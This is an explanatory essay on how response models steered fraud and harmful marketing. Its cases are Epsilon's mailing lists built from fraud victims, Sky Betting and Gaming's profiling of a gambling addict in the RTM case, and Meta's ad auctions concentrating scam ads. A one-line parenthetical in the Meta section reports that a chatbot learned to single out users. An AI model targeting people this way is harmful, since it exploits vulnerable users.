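Two court documents describe how the lists came about. One is the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) of Robert Reger, who built the unit and later oversaw it as a senior vice president, and David Lytle, who recruited its clients. The other is the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Epsilon, in which the company admitted a long statement of facts. The process went roughly like this:

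1. A client paid Epsilon and handed over information about its existing customers.
2. Epsilon pooled this with the records of other clients, mainly those in the same industry. It organised its sales units by industry so that each could recruit many clients of the same kind.
3. An algorithm used the pooled transactions to predict "responsive buyers" in a database of 100 million US households.
4. The client bought the names and addresses of the people most likely to respond, and posted its letters to them.
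5. Those who paid became the client's customers. When the client next shared its records, they became examples for the next model.

This is an ordinary response model, and it works the same way whatever the client sells. For a company that sells garden tools by catalogue, a response is a purchase. The unit's sweepstakes clients wrote to thousands of people at once, telling each of them that they had won a large prize and only had to pay a small fee to collect it. Anyone who responded was sending money to a fraudster, so the client's customer file was a list of victims. A model trained on that file predicted who else would become a victim, which meant Epsilon could build a model of fraud victims without anyone there setting out to do so.

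Pooling also removed the two obstacles that Herley saw to fraudsters using good models: a shortage of known victims and a reluctance to share results. Epsilon's clients generally had to share their records to buy a list, but they never had to deal with one another. Suppose, for illustration, that ten sweepstakes schemes have each supplied 20,000 past payers, and an eleventh joins with 500 of its own. The newcomer gets a list based on all 200,500 examples.

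Another broker's guilty plea suggests that these examples were valuable. Macromark, which supplied mailing lists to fraudsters, admitted that the most effective lists for a fraudulent mailing consisted of people who had fallen for similar letters. *Data Brokers, Elder Fraud, and Justice Department Investigations* (Simmons and Sherman, 2022), which compares Epsilon, Macromark and a third broker, KBM, quotes that admission.

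Epsilon kept using victims' records after the authorities had stopped the fraud that produced them. One of its clients, which the indictment calls D.R.C., mailed mass-produced letters claiming that a psychic had had a vision about the recipient. Epsilon sold D.R.C. data on more than 2 million consumers. In November 2014 a federal court ordered D.R.C. to stop committing mail fraud. Less than a year later, Lytle offered a prospective client data modelled from D.R.C.'s victim lists and remarked that D.R.C. "got popped". In February 2016 he and a colleague again used D.R.C.'s data while working on a model for other fraudulent clients.

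Charities' data entered the lists by the same route. A charity looking for new donors would share information about its existing ones, and Epsilon admitted that some of the data it sold to fraudsters came from charities, other non-profits and legitimate businesses, including some with many elderly customers or members. The court documents don't explain why the model rated these people as likely to respond. Probably, people who send a small cheque in reply to a charity's letter have similar data to people who send one in reply to a prize letter. A donor could therefore end up on a fraudster's list without ever entering a sweepstake or answering a scam.

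Epsilon admitted that its business with fraudsters had also made it better at finding potential customers for legitimate companies. Records about fraud victims may have helped a charity find some of its new donors.

### What the lists were worth to the fraudsters

Lytle said one client he had recruited took $20 from a buyer and sent back 50 cents' worth of paper and postage. That leaves $19.50 for each person who pays. If each letter cost 60 cents to address, print and post (an illustrative figure), about 3.1% of recipients would have to pay for the mailing to break even. Few letters from strangers get that response rate from people chosen at random, so whether the mailing made money could depend on having a good list.

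Between July 2008 and July 2017, the unit sold data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent schemes, though most of those people probably never paid. The damage is clearer for one client, which bought nearly 100 lists. According to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* (2024), this client used the data to defraud more than 218,000 people of more than $23.7 million, or about $109 each.

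Some victims were far above the average. More than 12,000 people, about one in 18, fell for that client's letters more than 20 times each. If every payment was at least $20, the usual size of the cheques listed in the indictment, those people lost over $5 million, more than a fifth of the total.

The indictment gives an example of how quickly payments could follow one another. On 13 June 2016, an Epsilon employee emailed a link to consumer data for a mailing at the end of that month. The data included a person identified as R.H., who posted a cheque for $20 on 3 August. By 7 September, R.H. had sent three more cheques, bringing the total to $90 in five weeks.

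It is harder to establish how much of this harm the model caused. The client could have bought other lists, which would surely have included some of the same people. Nobody compared the results with those from sending the same letters to names on an ordinary list. But the client came back for nearly 100 lists, so it presumably found them worth the money.

### What the staff knew

Epsilon's staff could see the fraud in the letters. New clients generally gave the unit a sample letter, which Lytle often passed on to colleagues. When he circulated an astrology letter in 2016, a vice president congratulated him on "this really shady signing". The indictment calls the vice president S.K., evidently Steven Kessler, who had supervised the unit and who pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail fraud in 2018.

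S.K. had raised concerns about D.R.C.'s false letters as early as 2010. Reger, then his supervisor, replied that somebody else in the unit would take over the account if S.K. stopped working with the client. S.K. kept working on the account. Several months after the court order against D.R.C., he wrote to Reger and Lytle that the client had brought in revenue for five years "but the law caught up with them".

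In September 2016 the Justice Department announced civil and criminal actions against a network of mail frauds aimed at elderly and vulnerable people. Several of the frauds were run by Epsilon clients. Reger wrote of one man named in the announcement, "We all knew he was crooked." Less than a month later, Lytle helped to sign up a new sweepstakes client, J.K.S. He already knew its representative. In a 2012 sales log, he had noted that this man used a "designated convict", someone whose name went on the mailing permits so that the real client would escape blame.

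N.C.D., a sweepstakes company, became a client in April 2017. Lytle noticed that it used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and that its corporate name was less than 60 days old although it claimed more than 178,000 customers. A fraud investigator would have looked for the same signs, but Lytle treated them as a credit risk and told the account executive to keep N.C.D. on a "short (receivables) leash", meaning that Epsilon shouldn't let it owe much money. The unit sold it 5,000 names in May. In July, N.C.D. reported that it had stopped mailing, and Lytle joked that either the first mailing had disappointed or "they went to jail". Soon afterwards N.C.D. asked for more data, and the unit supplied another 24,000 names.

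Prosecutors chose these emails to prove knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of Epsilon behaved. The motive within the unit is clear enough, though, because Reger, Lytle and S.K. all received incentive pay based partly on the unit's sales.

### Convictions, an appeal and a company without a conviction

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Epsilon with one count of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, but agreed to defer the prosecution for 30 months. Epsilon accepted responsibility for its employees' acts and agreed to pay $150 million, including a $22.5 million penalty and $127.5 million for victims. If the company kept to the agreement, the government would ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently. No court has convicted Epsilon over these sales. Of Epsilon, KBM and Macromark, only Macromark pleaded guilty, although Simmons and Sherman write that all three did.

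Simmons and Sherman also point out that the $150 million payment was less than a tenth of Epsilon's annual revenue, which they put at $2.1 billion. But the unit produced only about 1% of the company's revenue, or some $21 million a year on the same estimate, so the payment equalled about seven years of the unit's total sales, including those to honest clients. A company that calculated this beforehand would have had good reason to close the unit, though the salespeople would have had less reason to want that because their pay depended on selling lists.

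By 2024 the victims' fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, roughly $600 each. The agreement gave an independent claims administrator full access to Epsilon's books and records, so the administrator could contact victims directly. Research on unreported fraud suggests that many of them might never have come forward on their own.

In May 2024 a jury convicted Reger and Lytle of conspiracy and seven counts of mail fraud. It also convicted Reger of six counts of wire fraud and Lytle of 12. The Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* (2024) reports that the jury found both defendants knew the data was going to fraudsters. That September the judge sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48.

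On 23 January 2026, both men asked the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, to overturn their convictions. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reports that the judges questioned the government's conspiracy case against the former business manager, apparently Lytle. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

### Compliance programmes and deleted lists

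The three brokers sold similar data to similar customers, but the authorities asked different things of them:

| Broker | Legal outcome | Money | Duties concerning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims | Check clients and their letters |
| KBM | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | $42 million for victims | Run a compliance programme |
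| Macromark | Civil consent decree, 2017; later a guilty plea | $1 million in fines and forfeiture | Hand over victim lists, then delete them |

Epsilon's compliance programme mainly requires the company to look into clients who want consumer data, for instance by searching the websites of federal enforcement agencies, and to review the letters they plan to send. A client could show Epsilon a harmless letter and post a different one, so the agreement also calls for checks on what clients actually send, where these are "practicable and reasonable". Epsilon could do this by adding a few of its own addresses to each list and opening the mail that arrives at them.

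The government could charge Epsilon $10,000 a day if it failed to carry out a compliance measure and did not fix the failure in time. But the government decided that an independent monitor was unnecessary, citing the improvements Epsilon had already made, its promise to report on its progress, and the end of the misconduct in 2017. Epsilon had by then dissolved the unit and parted with the employees it knew to be involved, so the decision was not unreasonable. However, the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme works.

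Macromark's consent decree required the company to give its own lawyers and the government's lawyers, within 30 days, copies of the mailing lists it had compiled from people who answered the deceptive mailings covered by the case. It then had to delete its own copies and confirm in writing that it had done so. Simmons (2022), in *The Justice Department's Agreement With a Data Broker That Facilitated Elder Fraud*, quotes the order and argues that it did more to protect victims than the agreements with Epsilon and KBM. The decree also required a compliance officer to vet Macromark's clients and report to the government for five years.

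Handing the lists over before deleting them was sensible, because the authorities could then warn the people on them, as in the postal trial. The Justice Department wrote to Macromark's victims to tell them that the prizes were false. If Epsilon had wiped its records in January 2021, the claims administrator would have struggled to find the people it was supposed to pay.

Macromark's order would not have been enough for Epsilon, however. It covered lists of people who had responded to deceptive mail, but Epsilon's models also found people who merely resembled them. Deleting the responders' names would leave these other people on every list already built from the responders' data. An equivalent order for Epsilon would have had to cover the fraudulent clients' transaction records, any saved models trained on them and the lists those models had produced. Epsilon had to stop selling to fraudsters,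 but it could keep any models trained on their victims' data. Simmons and Sherman rightly criticise the Epsilon and KBM agreements for requiring no changes to the brokers' algorithms.

Neither remedy can take back a list that a fraudster already has. Epsilon also agreed to let consumers ask it not to sell their data, as far as the law requires, but this is of little use to someone who has never heard of the company.

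### Controls when the seller knows

Epsilon's staff already had the kind of information about buyers that many controls on data sales are meant to give the seller. They had read the letters and followed the news of enforcement actions, the two things Epsilon's later compliance programme requires somebody to check. The unit needed a person who would act on this information and whose pay did not depend on the sale.

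KBM had such a person, at least on paper. Its finance department looked into a prospective client, found online complaints that the business was a scam, and blocked the sale by refusing it credit. A vice president and a general manager then talked the finance controller into approving the client, and KBM licensed it the names of more than 100,000 people. The general manager had earlier responded to another client's fraudulent letter by asking who responds to such things, then added, "Obviously we have those people." The finance department's veto was weak because senior sales staff could get it reversed. Macromark's compliance officer was in a better position to resist because he or she had to report to the government.

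Criminal liability gives the seller a personal reason to refuse fraudulent clients. The ten-year sentence given to a senior vice president may deter others. But the 2016 actions against the unit's clients did not deter its staff, who kept signing up similar clients, and the sentences came seven years after the last sale that Epsilon admitted. Even if the sentences deter other brokers, they don't help the people whose names the unit had already sold.

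Epsilon could have kept customer records from sweepstakes and astrology mailers out of its database, a restriction that would have depended less on anyone's conscience. An auditor can check whether a database contains a client's records much more easily than they can establish what a salesperson believed about the client. Legitimate prize promotions would have lost some useful data. Fraudsters could still have bought lists modelled on charity donors and mail-order customers, but those lists would no longer have drawn on data about people who had paid fraudsters before.

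Epsilon could have followed a narrower rule: whenever a court or regulator acted against a client for fraud, it would lock that client's records and open them only to the authorities. This would have barely affected honest businesses, and it would have kept D.R.C.'s victims out of the data that Lytle offered in October 2015 and the model built in February 2016. It would not have prevented the five years of sales to D.R.C. before the court order, which only someone willing to turn the client away could have stopped.

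## Sky Betting and Gaming's marketing models and safer-gambling checks

Online betting companies pose a harder problem than Epsilon, whose staff sold lists to people they knew to be crooks. Betting is legal and most customers come to no harm, but a minority cannot stop. A British betting company may therefore use a value model to estimate how much money a customer will bring in, and a harm model to estimate how likely gambling is to hurt them. The lawsuit *RTM v Bonne Terre* shows how Sky Betting and Gaming used both on one man.

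RTM is the courts' name for a man who describes himself as a recovering gambling addict. His claim covers 2017 to early 2019. According to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025), he lost £46,000 to gambling, then asked for the company's records on him. Those records and later disclosures in the lawsuit filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

### How the company predicted his value

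The company held about 500 behavioural data points on each customer at any one time and updated them in real time, according to Computer Weekly's report *High Court*. They included the customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". The marketing team used them to sort customers into groups and build propensity models, the response models described earlier. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes one model that estimated whether people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, and another that estimated whether bingo players would try side games. The company could also flag customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product and improve its offers to them, though a safer-gambling team might have seen the same activity as a warning sign.

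The company also recorded how customers responded to each offer and used the responses to update its models for later campaigns. The trial judge called this "something of a continuous feedback loop". If compulsive gamblers respond more often than other people, such a system will tend to send them more offers, even if nobody designed it to identify them.

RTM began receiving direct marketing on 28 July 2017. By the end of 2018 the company had sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails, or between two and three a day. The Guardian reports that when he stopped using the site, the company labelled him as someone to "win back".

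Win-back offers are designed to produce uplift, since a lapsed customer might not bet without one. But some customers lapse because they are trying to quit, and for them a successful offer means a relapse. Betting records alone may not distinguish these customers from people who got bored.

The Guardian reports that RTM often deposited money as a direct result of the emails, but no court has decided how much they added to his losses. More generally, Gambling Research Australia (2024) analysed 4,020 observations of bettors over time and found that each additional direct message was associated with more bets, higher spending and more harm. The study concludes that the messages caused the increases, but some of the association could arise because companies with good response models send more messages to people who are already about to bet more.

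### Why the harm check missed him

Sky Betting and Gaming could suppress marketing to customers it considered at high risk. Its witnesses accepted at trial that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk of harm, or already suffering it.

Part of the reason is that gambling revenue comes disproportionately from a few people. SBC News (2020), a trade publication, discussed figures from nine operators in which about 3% of customers supplied 34% of deposits. This means the average customer in the top group deposited roughly 17 times as much as the average customer outside it, although the operators defined the group in different ways. Some of these people are rich enough to afford it, while others are spending money they need for rent. Predicting a customer's value doesn't require telling the two apart as long as both keep depositing.

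The harm model was supposed to tell them apart, but it never rated RTM's risk high enough to stop the marketing, even though he was spending all the money he could get. The judge found that the company had set its financial triggers "beyond the realistically possible reach of a man of the claimant's modest means".

Suppose a company stops marketing to anyone who loses £3,000 in a month. A warehouse worker who takes home £1,600 a month and gambles away all of it would never reach the trigger, while a surgeon who takes home £12,000 would reach it after losing a quarter of her pay. A trigger set in pounds mostly picks out people who have a lot to lose, so it is close to a second measure of customer value. Measuring losses against income would fix this, but the company would have to ask for or estimate each customer's income.

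It is also harder to predict harm than customer value from betting data. A betting company sees every deposit, so it can soon check its predictions of value. Its accounts don't show who has missed a rent payment or lied to a partner, so researchers have to collect that information separately. Open Policy Making's *Combatting problem gambling with data analytics* (2015) describes a study that collected 4,001 responses to a standard problem-gambling questionnaire from people who held bookmakers' loyalty cards and had played on gambling machines. The researchers linked the responses to the card records to look for patterns of play associated with high scores. GambleAware (2017) surveyed over 160,000 customers of four online operators to see whether the operators' own data could reveal problem gambling.

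Sky Betting and Gaming took part in a later stage of that research, which tested messages to customers already identified as at risk. GambleAware found that messages that made the deposit-limit tool easier to reach led more customers to set limits, both at Sky and at another operator, bet365. Telling people that their gambling was riskier than other people's did not help. Setting a limit is only a partial measure of success, since a customer can set it too high to matter. But the trial shows that the company could use behavioural data to choose which customers to protect, as well as which to send offers.

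Bonello and Griffiths point out that gambling companies were already tracking behaviour for marketing when researchers proposed using such tracking to protect customers, and that commercial interests may take priority. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Sky Betting and Gaming did not suspend RTM's account for safer-gambling reasons until late 2018 or early 2019, about a year and a half after the emails began.

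### Two rulings on consent

British law requires a company to get a person's consent before placing cookies (small files that track browsing) on their device or sending them marketing emails like these. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the company has to prove it.

RTM argued that he had never opted in, but the company's records indicated otherwise. In April 2017 he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences, and two days later it began sending him offers. In April 2018 the company asked customers to consent again before new data protection rules took effect. He ticked the boxes accepting its terms and privacy notice and kept his existing marketing preferences. He did not remember doing any of this, and said that he would have ticked the boxes to make the text go away.

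In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in his favour in the High Court, on a ground he had not argued. She thought he had probably done something to start the emails, and accepted that he may even have craved them. She then asked whether he had really understood and wanted what he was agreeing to. If he had not, his consent could still count if he had freely chosen to skip the small print. She found that he had not chosen freely, because he clicked through the boxes to get to the gambling and his addiction had impaired his autonomy. This made his consent invalid and the marketing unlawful. She called the decision possibly "a fine balance". The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that she confined it to the facts of the case and the practices of the time.

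On 21 April 2026 three Court of Appeal judges unanimously set her decision aside. *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) holds that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. A court decides whether consent is valid by looking at what the company told the customer, what choice it offered and the general relationship between them. The customer's actual state of mind does not matter, even if addiction impaired it.

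Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, relied first on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes. Earlier European cases had also concentrated on what companies did, such as ticking the box in advance or writing misleading terms. He also argued that, in practice, no company could be sure of complying with the High Court's test. Even a perfect consent form would fail if the person filling it in had an addiction that the company couldn't know about. The same problem would arise for a shop selling alcohol, or if someone was blackmailing a customer into ticking the box. He also held that the trial had been unfair to the company because it had not had a proper chance to answer the argument about addiction.

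The company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had agreed that the test should be objective, but accepted that consent might fail if the company knew, or ought to have known, about a customer's gambling problem. The court rejected this compromise too, which left vulnerable customers with less protection through consent than the company had proposed. The compromise would have required companies to prove either that a customer was not impaired or that they had no reason to know of the impairment. The law also has a special consent rule for children, which suggests that Parliament and the European legislators would have written one for other vulnerable people if they had wanted it.

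Warby suggested two other ways to protect them. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his tick might no longer be "unambiguous". Using his data might also be unfair, a separate breach of data protection law, if the company knew or should have known that something was overpowering his will. Nobody had argued either point, so the court did not decide them.

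### What remains of the trial findings

The appeal removed the judgment against the company but did not challenge most of what the trial revealed about its models.

| Trial finding | After the Court of Appeal's ruling |
|---|---|
| The company modelled customers' behaviour and treated RTM as high value | Not a ground of appeal |
| Its financial triggers were beyond his means | Not a ground of appeal |
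| What he did to start the emails was too uncertain to count as an opt-in | Overturned: he probably ticked a box |
| Addiction made his consent invalid | Overturned |
| The company used cookies to personalise its direct marketing to him | Overturned for lack of evidence |
| Profiling him for marketing was necessarily unlawful | Overturned, with its lawfulness left open |

Sky Betting and Gaming's evidence was that it used cookie data for advertisements on social media and other websites, which RTM had not complained about. It built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions with the company. A ban on tracking cookies would have left most of RTM's profile intact, because the most revealing data came from his own betting. The company did accept that its way of getting consent to cookies before the 2018 update had been inadequate.

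Headlines after the trial also gave the wrong impression of the judge's view of profiling. She called it "parasitic" on the collection of data and the delivery of marketing, meaning that it had no separate purpose and so no separate legal justification, not that the company was a parasite. The appeal judges rejected her conclusions about consent and cookies, so her conclusion about profiling also failed.

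In April, the Court of Appeal found that RTM had probably opted in, but it did not decide whether the opt-in met all the legal conditions. It said the case had to return to the High Court, which had not yet decided his claims that the company used his data unfairly and broke other data protection rules. He also argues that the data revealed an addiction, which would make it subject to stricter rules. If a court agreed, harm models might also need stronger legal protection, since they are designed to reveal addiction.

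The dispute over consent is not finished either. On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of his appeal. Its case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists two procedural questions and the question of whether consent has a subjective element, but does not specify which of them the permission covers.

### Certainty for companies and protection for gamblers

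The company's lawyers welcomed the appeal ruling because it gave certainty. On the podcast iGaming Daily, Patrick Rennie asked what would happen to Tesco, the supermarket chain, if it emailed a beer offer to someone who turned out to be an alcoholic. His colleague Adelaide Lopez noted that RTM's trial had included no diagnosis or expert evidence of addiction. She argued that customers should keep the right to make their own commercial choices, and that those who no longer want marketing can unsubscribe.

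These are good reasons for not making the validity of a tick depend on something a company can't discover, but not for relying on the tick to protect a compulsive gambler. A person who can take or leave a free bet may refuse the emails because they are annoying, while someone who craves the next bet has a strong reason to accept them. The craving also makes it harder to unsubscribe. Consent therefore protects compulsive gamblers less than it protects people who don't want the marketing.

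The argument that a company cannot know a customer's state of mind is also less persuasive when the company sells betting and models behaviour in such detail. Sky Betting and Gaming could see how often RTM deposited money, how he responded to offers and when he came back. But those records could not prove that he was addicted, and many people with similar records may have been fine.

A harm model can be useful without being certain, though, because the cost of wrongly stopping somebody's marketing is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending the emails prevents £500 of harm on average if the customer is a problem gambler, and otherwise costs the customer and the company £50 between them in lost offers and profit. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever

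p × £500 > (1 − p) × £50,

where p is the probability that the customer is a problem gambler. The threshold is about 9%. A bank that blocked payments on such weak evidence would cause far more inconvenience. The betting company, however, loses revenue when it stops marketing to a problem gambler and does not itself suffer the harm. If it chooses its own trigger with only profit in mind, it will choose one that is much too high.

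### When it pays not to know

Data protection law sometimes lets a company use personal data without consent, on the basis of its own "legitimate interests". At trial, the company's barrister conceded that a gambling company could not use this basis to send marketing to someone it had reason to know was a problem gambler. The trial judge treated the concession as if it covered RTM, but the Court of Appeal pointed out that she had not found that the company had any reason to know he was a problem gambler.

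The concession removes only one justification for using the data and leaves consent available as another. On the Court of Appeal's reading, a company could still rely on a consent box ticked by a customer it knew to be addicted, unless one of Warby's two untested arguments succeeded.

A rule based on what a company knew could reward it for not finding out which customers are being harmed. Once a harm model flags a customer, the company has reason to know about the problem and may have to stop marketing to someone profitable. If the company sets the threshold too high for anyone on an ordinary wage to reach, the model won't flag those customers and the marketing will continue. A court could reduce this incentive by asking what the company should have noticed in the data it already held, but someone would then have to define how carefully a company must look.

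That is mainly a job for the Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies in Great Britain. Its *Evidence theme 4* acknowledges that operators depend on their customers for revenue, but the Commission's customer-interaction requirements oblige them to protect those customers from harm. The version that the Commission introduced in stages from September 2022, well after RTM's account was suspended, required online operators to monitor indicators of harm, such as spending, time spent gambling and patterns of play, and to act on them. It also required them to stop marketing to customers who showed strong indicators. Requiring companies to monitor for harm addresses deliberate ignorance better than requiring them to act only once they know of it. However, the rules let each operator define which indicators counted as strong, so a company could still set its triggers too high unless the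 Commission checked them.

The appeal does not weaken these duties. Lopez told iGaming Daily that a "know or should have known" standard still applies to safer gambling, citing the 2025 Gibson judgment. A court must also consider the Commission's codes when they are relevant.

The Commission has fined companies for marketing to customers who had already identified themselves. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the Commission fined Sky Betting and Gaming £1.17 million in 2022 for sending promotional emails to people who had excluded themselves from gambling or opted out of marketing. In 2023 it fined Paddy Power £490,000 over a notification to self-excluded customers. An operator can prevent such mistakes by checking its mailing list against a list of these customers. To find what went wrong for RTM, the Commission would have to examine the harm model itself and check whether someone on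 a low income could ever trigger it.

A company could run that check before it puts anyone into a high-value or win-back campaign. It would compare the customer's losses with a reasonable estimate of their income, and if their betting surged without explanation, it would pause the offers until someone had investigated. The marketing team would need to know only that a customer was off limits, because a score showing who finds it hardest to stop gambling would help the team choose whom to tempt. If Sky Betting and Gaming had worked this way in 2017, it would probably have stopped sending RTM marketing that encouraged him to gamble, though he could still have opened the app and lost his wages.

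## Meta's ad delivery system and people who click on scam ads

Epsilon gave fraudsters names and addresses, and Sky Betting and Gaming used its predictions to sell its own bets. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells ad space and largely decides which users see each ad. A fraudster who buys an ad benefits from Meta's predictions about its users without seeing the predictions.

### How the auction chooses who sees an ad

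An advertiser first describes who may see its ad, for instance by age, location or interests, and what it wants them to do, such as click or buy. Each time one of those people is due to see an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at them. Instagram's help page *How Instagram ads use machine learning* explains that the ad with the highest "total value score" wins, even if another advertiser bid more. Power Digital Marketing's *Understanding Facebook’s Advertising Delivery System* gives the formula as

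total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality.

The estimated action rate comes from a response model. If an advertiser bids $2 for a click, showing the ad to someone with a 1% chance of clicking is worth 2 cents, and showing it to someone with a 3% chance is worth 6 cents. A higher prediction therefore helps an ad in the same way as a higher bid.

The predictions draw on what people do on and off Meta's services. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta staff, describes a 72-number summary of each user that reflects, among other things, the pages they liked and how often they clicked on ads. The researchers also examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared different campaigns. Meta split users between the campaigns at random, but the auction then determined who saw the ads,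 and 22% of the measured differences between audiences were large enough to matter by a common standard. Some of these differences came from advertisers' choices about budgets and targeting.

Advertisers can also upload a list of people and ask Meta to find others like them, called a "lookalike audience". A fraudster with a list of past victims could use this to get roughly what Epsilon sold, except that Meta would not share the new names.

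Meta also helps advertisers tailor their ads. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the news agency Reuters, tested Meta's checks by placing ads in which he asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. Meta's software suggested ten variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and Meta offered to test them all and spend his money on whichever did best. He declined, but his own version still reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. He told everyone who inquired that he was a reporter. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his account.

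### How a click changes later auctions

Suppose a man clicks on an ad for a cryptocurrency scam. The click goes into his record and into the data used to train the response model. If his predicted response rate for similar ads rises from 0.5% to 1% (illustrative figures), a $5 bid for his click is worth 5 cents each time the ad is shown instead of 2.5, so the next crypto scam ad is more likely to win the auction. He then sees more of these ads, and each further click can raise the prediction again.

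The same thing happens to people who click on ads for fishing rods. Nobody at Meta has to look for gullible people or even have a category for them, because the model only needs to predict who will click on what. (A later experiment found that a chatbot can learn to single out users in a similar way.)

A click is weaker evidence of susceptibility than a payment, since some people click out of curiosity and leave. But advertisers can ask Meta to target people likely to buy rather than click. If a fraudster's website sent data on its "sales" to Meta, the model would learn from data on victims, as Epsilon's did.

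The quality part of the score is supposed to limit the reach of bad ads. It is based partly on sensational language and how many people hide the ad, but a person who believes an ad has no reason to hide it.

According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, people who click on one scam ad will probably see more, because Meta's ad system tries to match ads to each user's interests. The documents don't show how many more scam ads these people see, or how many of these people lose money.

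Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) provide independent evidence in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. They recorded the Facebook ads that 132 Americans saw on their computers over three months each, and classified more than 32,000 by hand. Only 1.8% were deceptive, but 36 participants received 80% of the showings of the deceptive ads. Showings of ordinary ads were also concentrated, partly because some people use Facebook more, but less so, with 60 participants receiving 80% of them.

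To separate Meta's choices from the advertisers', Ali and colleagues looked at ads that any American adult was eligible to see. The share of these ads that they classed as problematic, a category that includes clickbait and loan offers as well as scams, was 7.7 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people. For deceptive ads alone, the age difference was not statistically significant. Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ads, by 2.8 points, but the study had only 16 Hispanic participants. The results show that Meta's delivery system can concentrate bad ads on some groups even when advertisers don't target them. The researchers had no record of participants' earlier clicks, so they could not tell whether those clicks were the reason.

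### What Meta's documents reveal about scam ads

The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from several parts of the company, including its finance and safety teams. One from December 2024 estimates that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another puts Meta's revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. Together these figures imply that fraudsters paid Meta about an eighth of a cent each time an ad appeared, far less than the 2 cents per contact in the earlier invented example.

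In late 2024 Meta also projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads. He told Reuters that the true figure was lower but would not give it. In a statement to the newsletter Platformer for its article *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said only that fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue.

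Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Neither figure measures how many scam ads people still see. Removals can also rise because fraudsters are posting more, and reports can also fall because people have stopped bothering to file them. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages, which would have given users a reason to stop reporting.

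Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. The company bans an advertiser only if this estimate is at least 95%. If Meta set the threshold by weighing the harm of banning an honest advertiser against the harm of keeping a fraudulent one, it treated the first as 19 times as bad as the second (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). If the estimates are accurate, Meta doesn't ban advertisers with a score of 90%, even though nine out of ten of them are frauds.

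However, Meta applies "penalty bids" to suspected fraudsters below the threshold, which make it more expensive for them to win an ad auction. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. But Meta earns more from each scam ad that still wins.

### Whom a penalty protects

A hypothetical auction shows a weakness in this approach. A scam advertiser bids $5 for a response and competes with an honest ad worth 3 cents. The example ignores the quality score and assumes the penalty halves the scam ad's total value.

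| Illustrative auction | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted response to the scam | 0.8% | 2% |
| Scam's score | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| Scam's score after the penalty | 2 cents | 5 cents |
| Honest ad's score | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Winner after the penalty | Honest ad | Scam |

The penalty raises the predicted response rate that the scam ad needs to win the auction from 0.6% to 1.2%. It therefore protects people whose predicted rates fall between those two figures, but the ad still reaches the people most likely to respond.

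Suppose that 90,000 people resemble the first user and 10,000 resemble the second. Before the penalty, the scam reaches all of them and can expect 920 responses. Afterwards, it reaches only the 10,000 who resemble the second user and can expect 200. Preventing more than three-quarters of the responses is a real success and fits with Meta's report of fewer complaints. But the people most likely to respond now make up the scam's whole audience instead of a tenth of it, and none of them is better off. This effect is inferred from how the auction works, and the documents do not report it.

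Fraudsters can also offset the penalty by bidding more. In the example, a bid of $10 would cancel it. A fraudster who makes $8 from an average response couldn't afford that bid, but one who makes $100 could, so the penalty is least effective against the scams that take the most money from each person.

Meta could avoid this by not personalising ads from advertisers it suspects. In the example, the average predicted response across all 100,000 people is 0.92%. If Meta used that average for everyone, the scam would score 4.6 cents before the penalty and 2.3 cents after it, and would lose every auction. This would also hurt honest advertisers that Meta wrongly suspects, because their ads would no longer go to the people most interested in them.

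Meta has made a similar change to ad delivery before. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination, it altered its system so that the people who saw housing ads would better match the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, 2025) found that the change reduced the disparities but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached. Higher prices mean that fewer people see an ad, which is a drawback for housing but would be an advantage for ads that are probably scams.

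### When better predictions harm users

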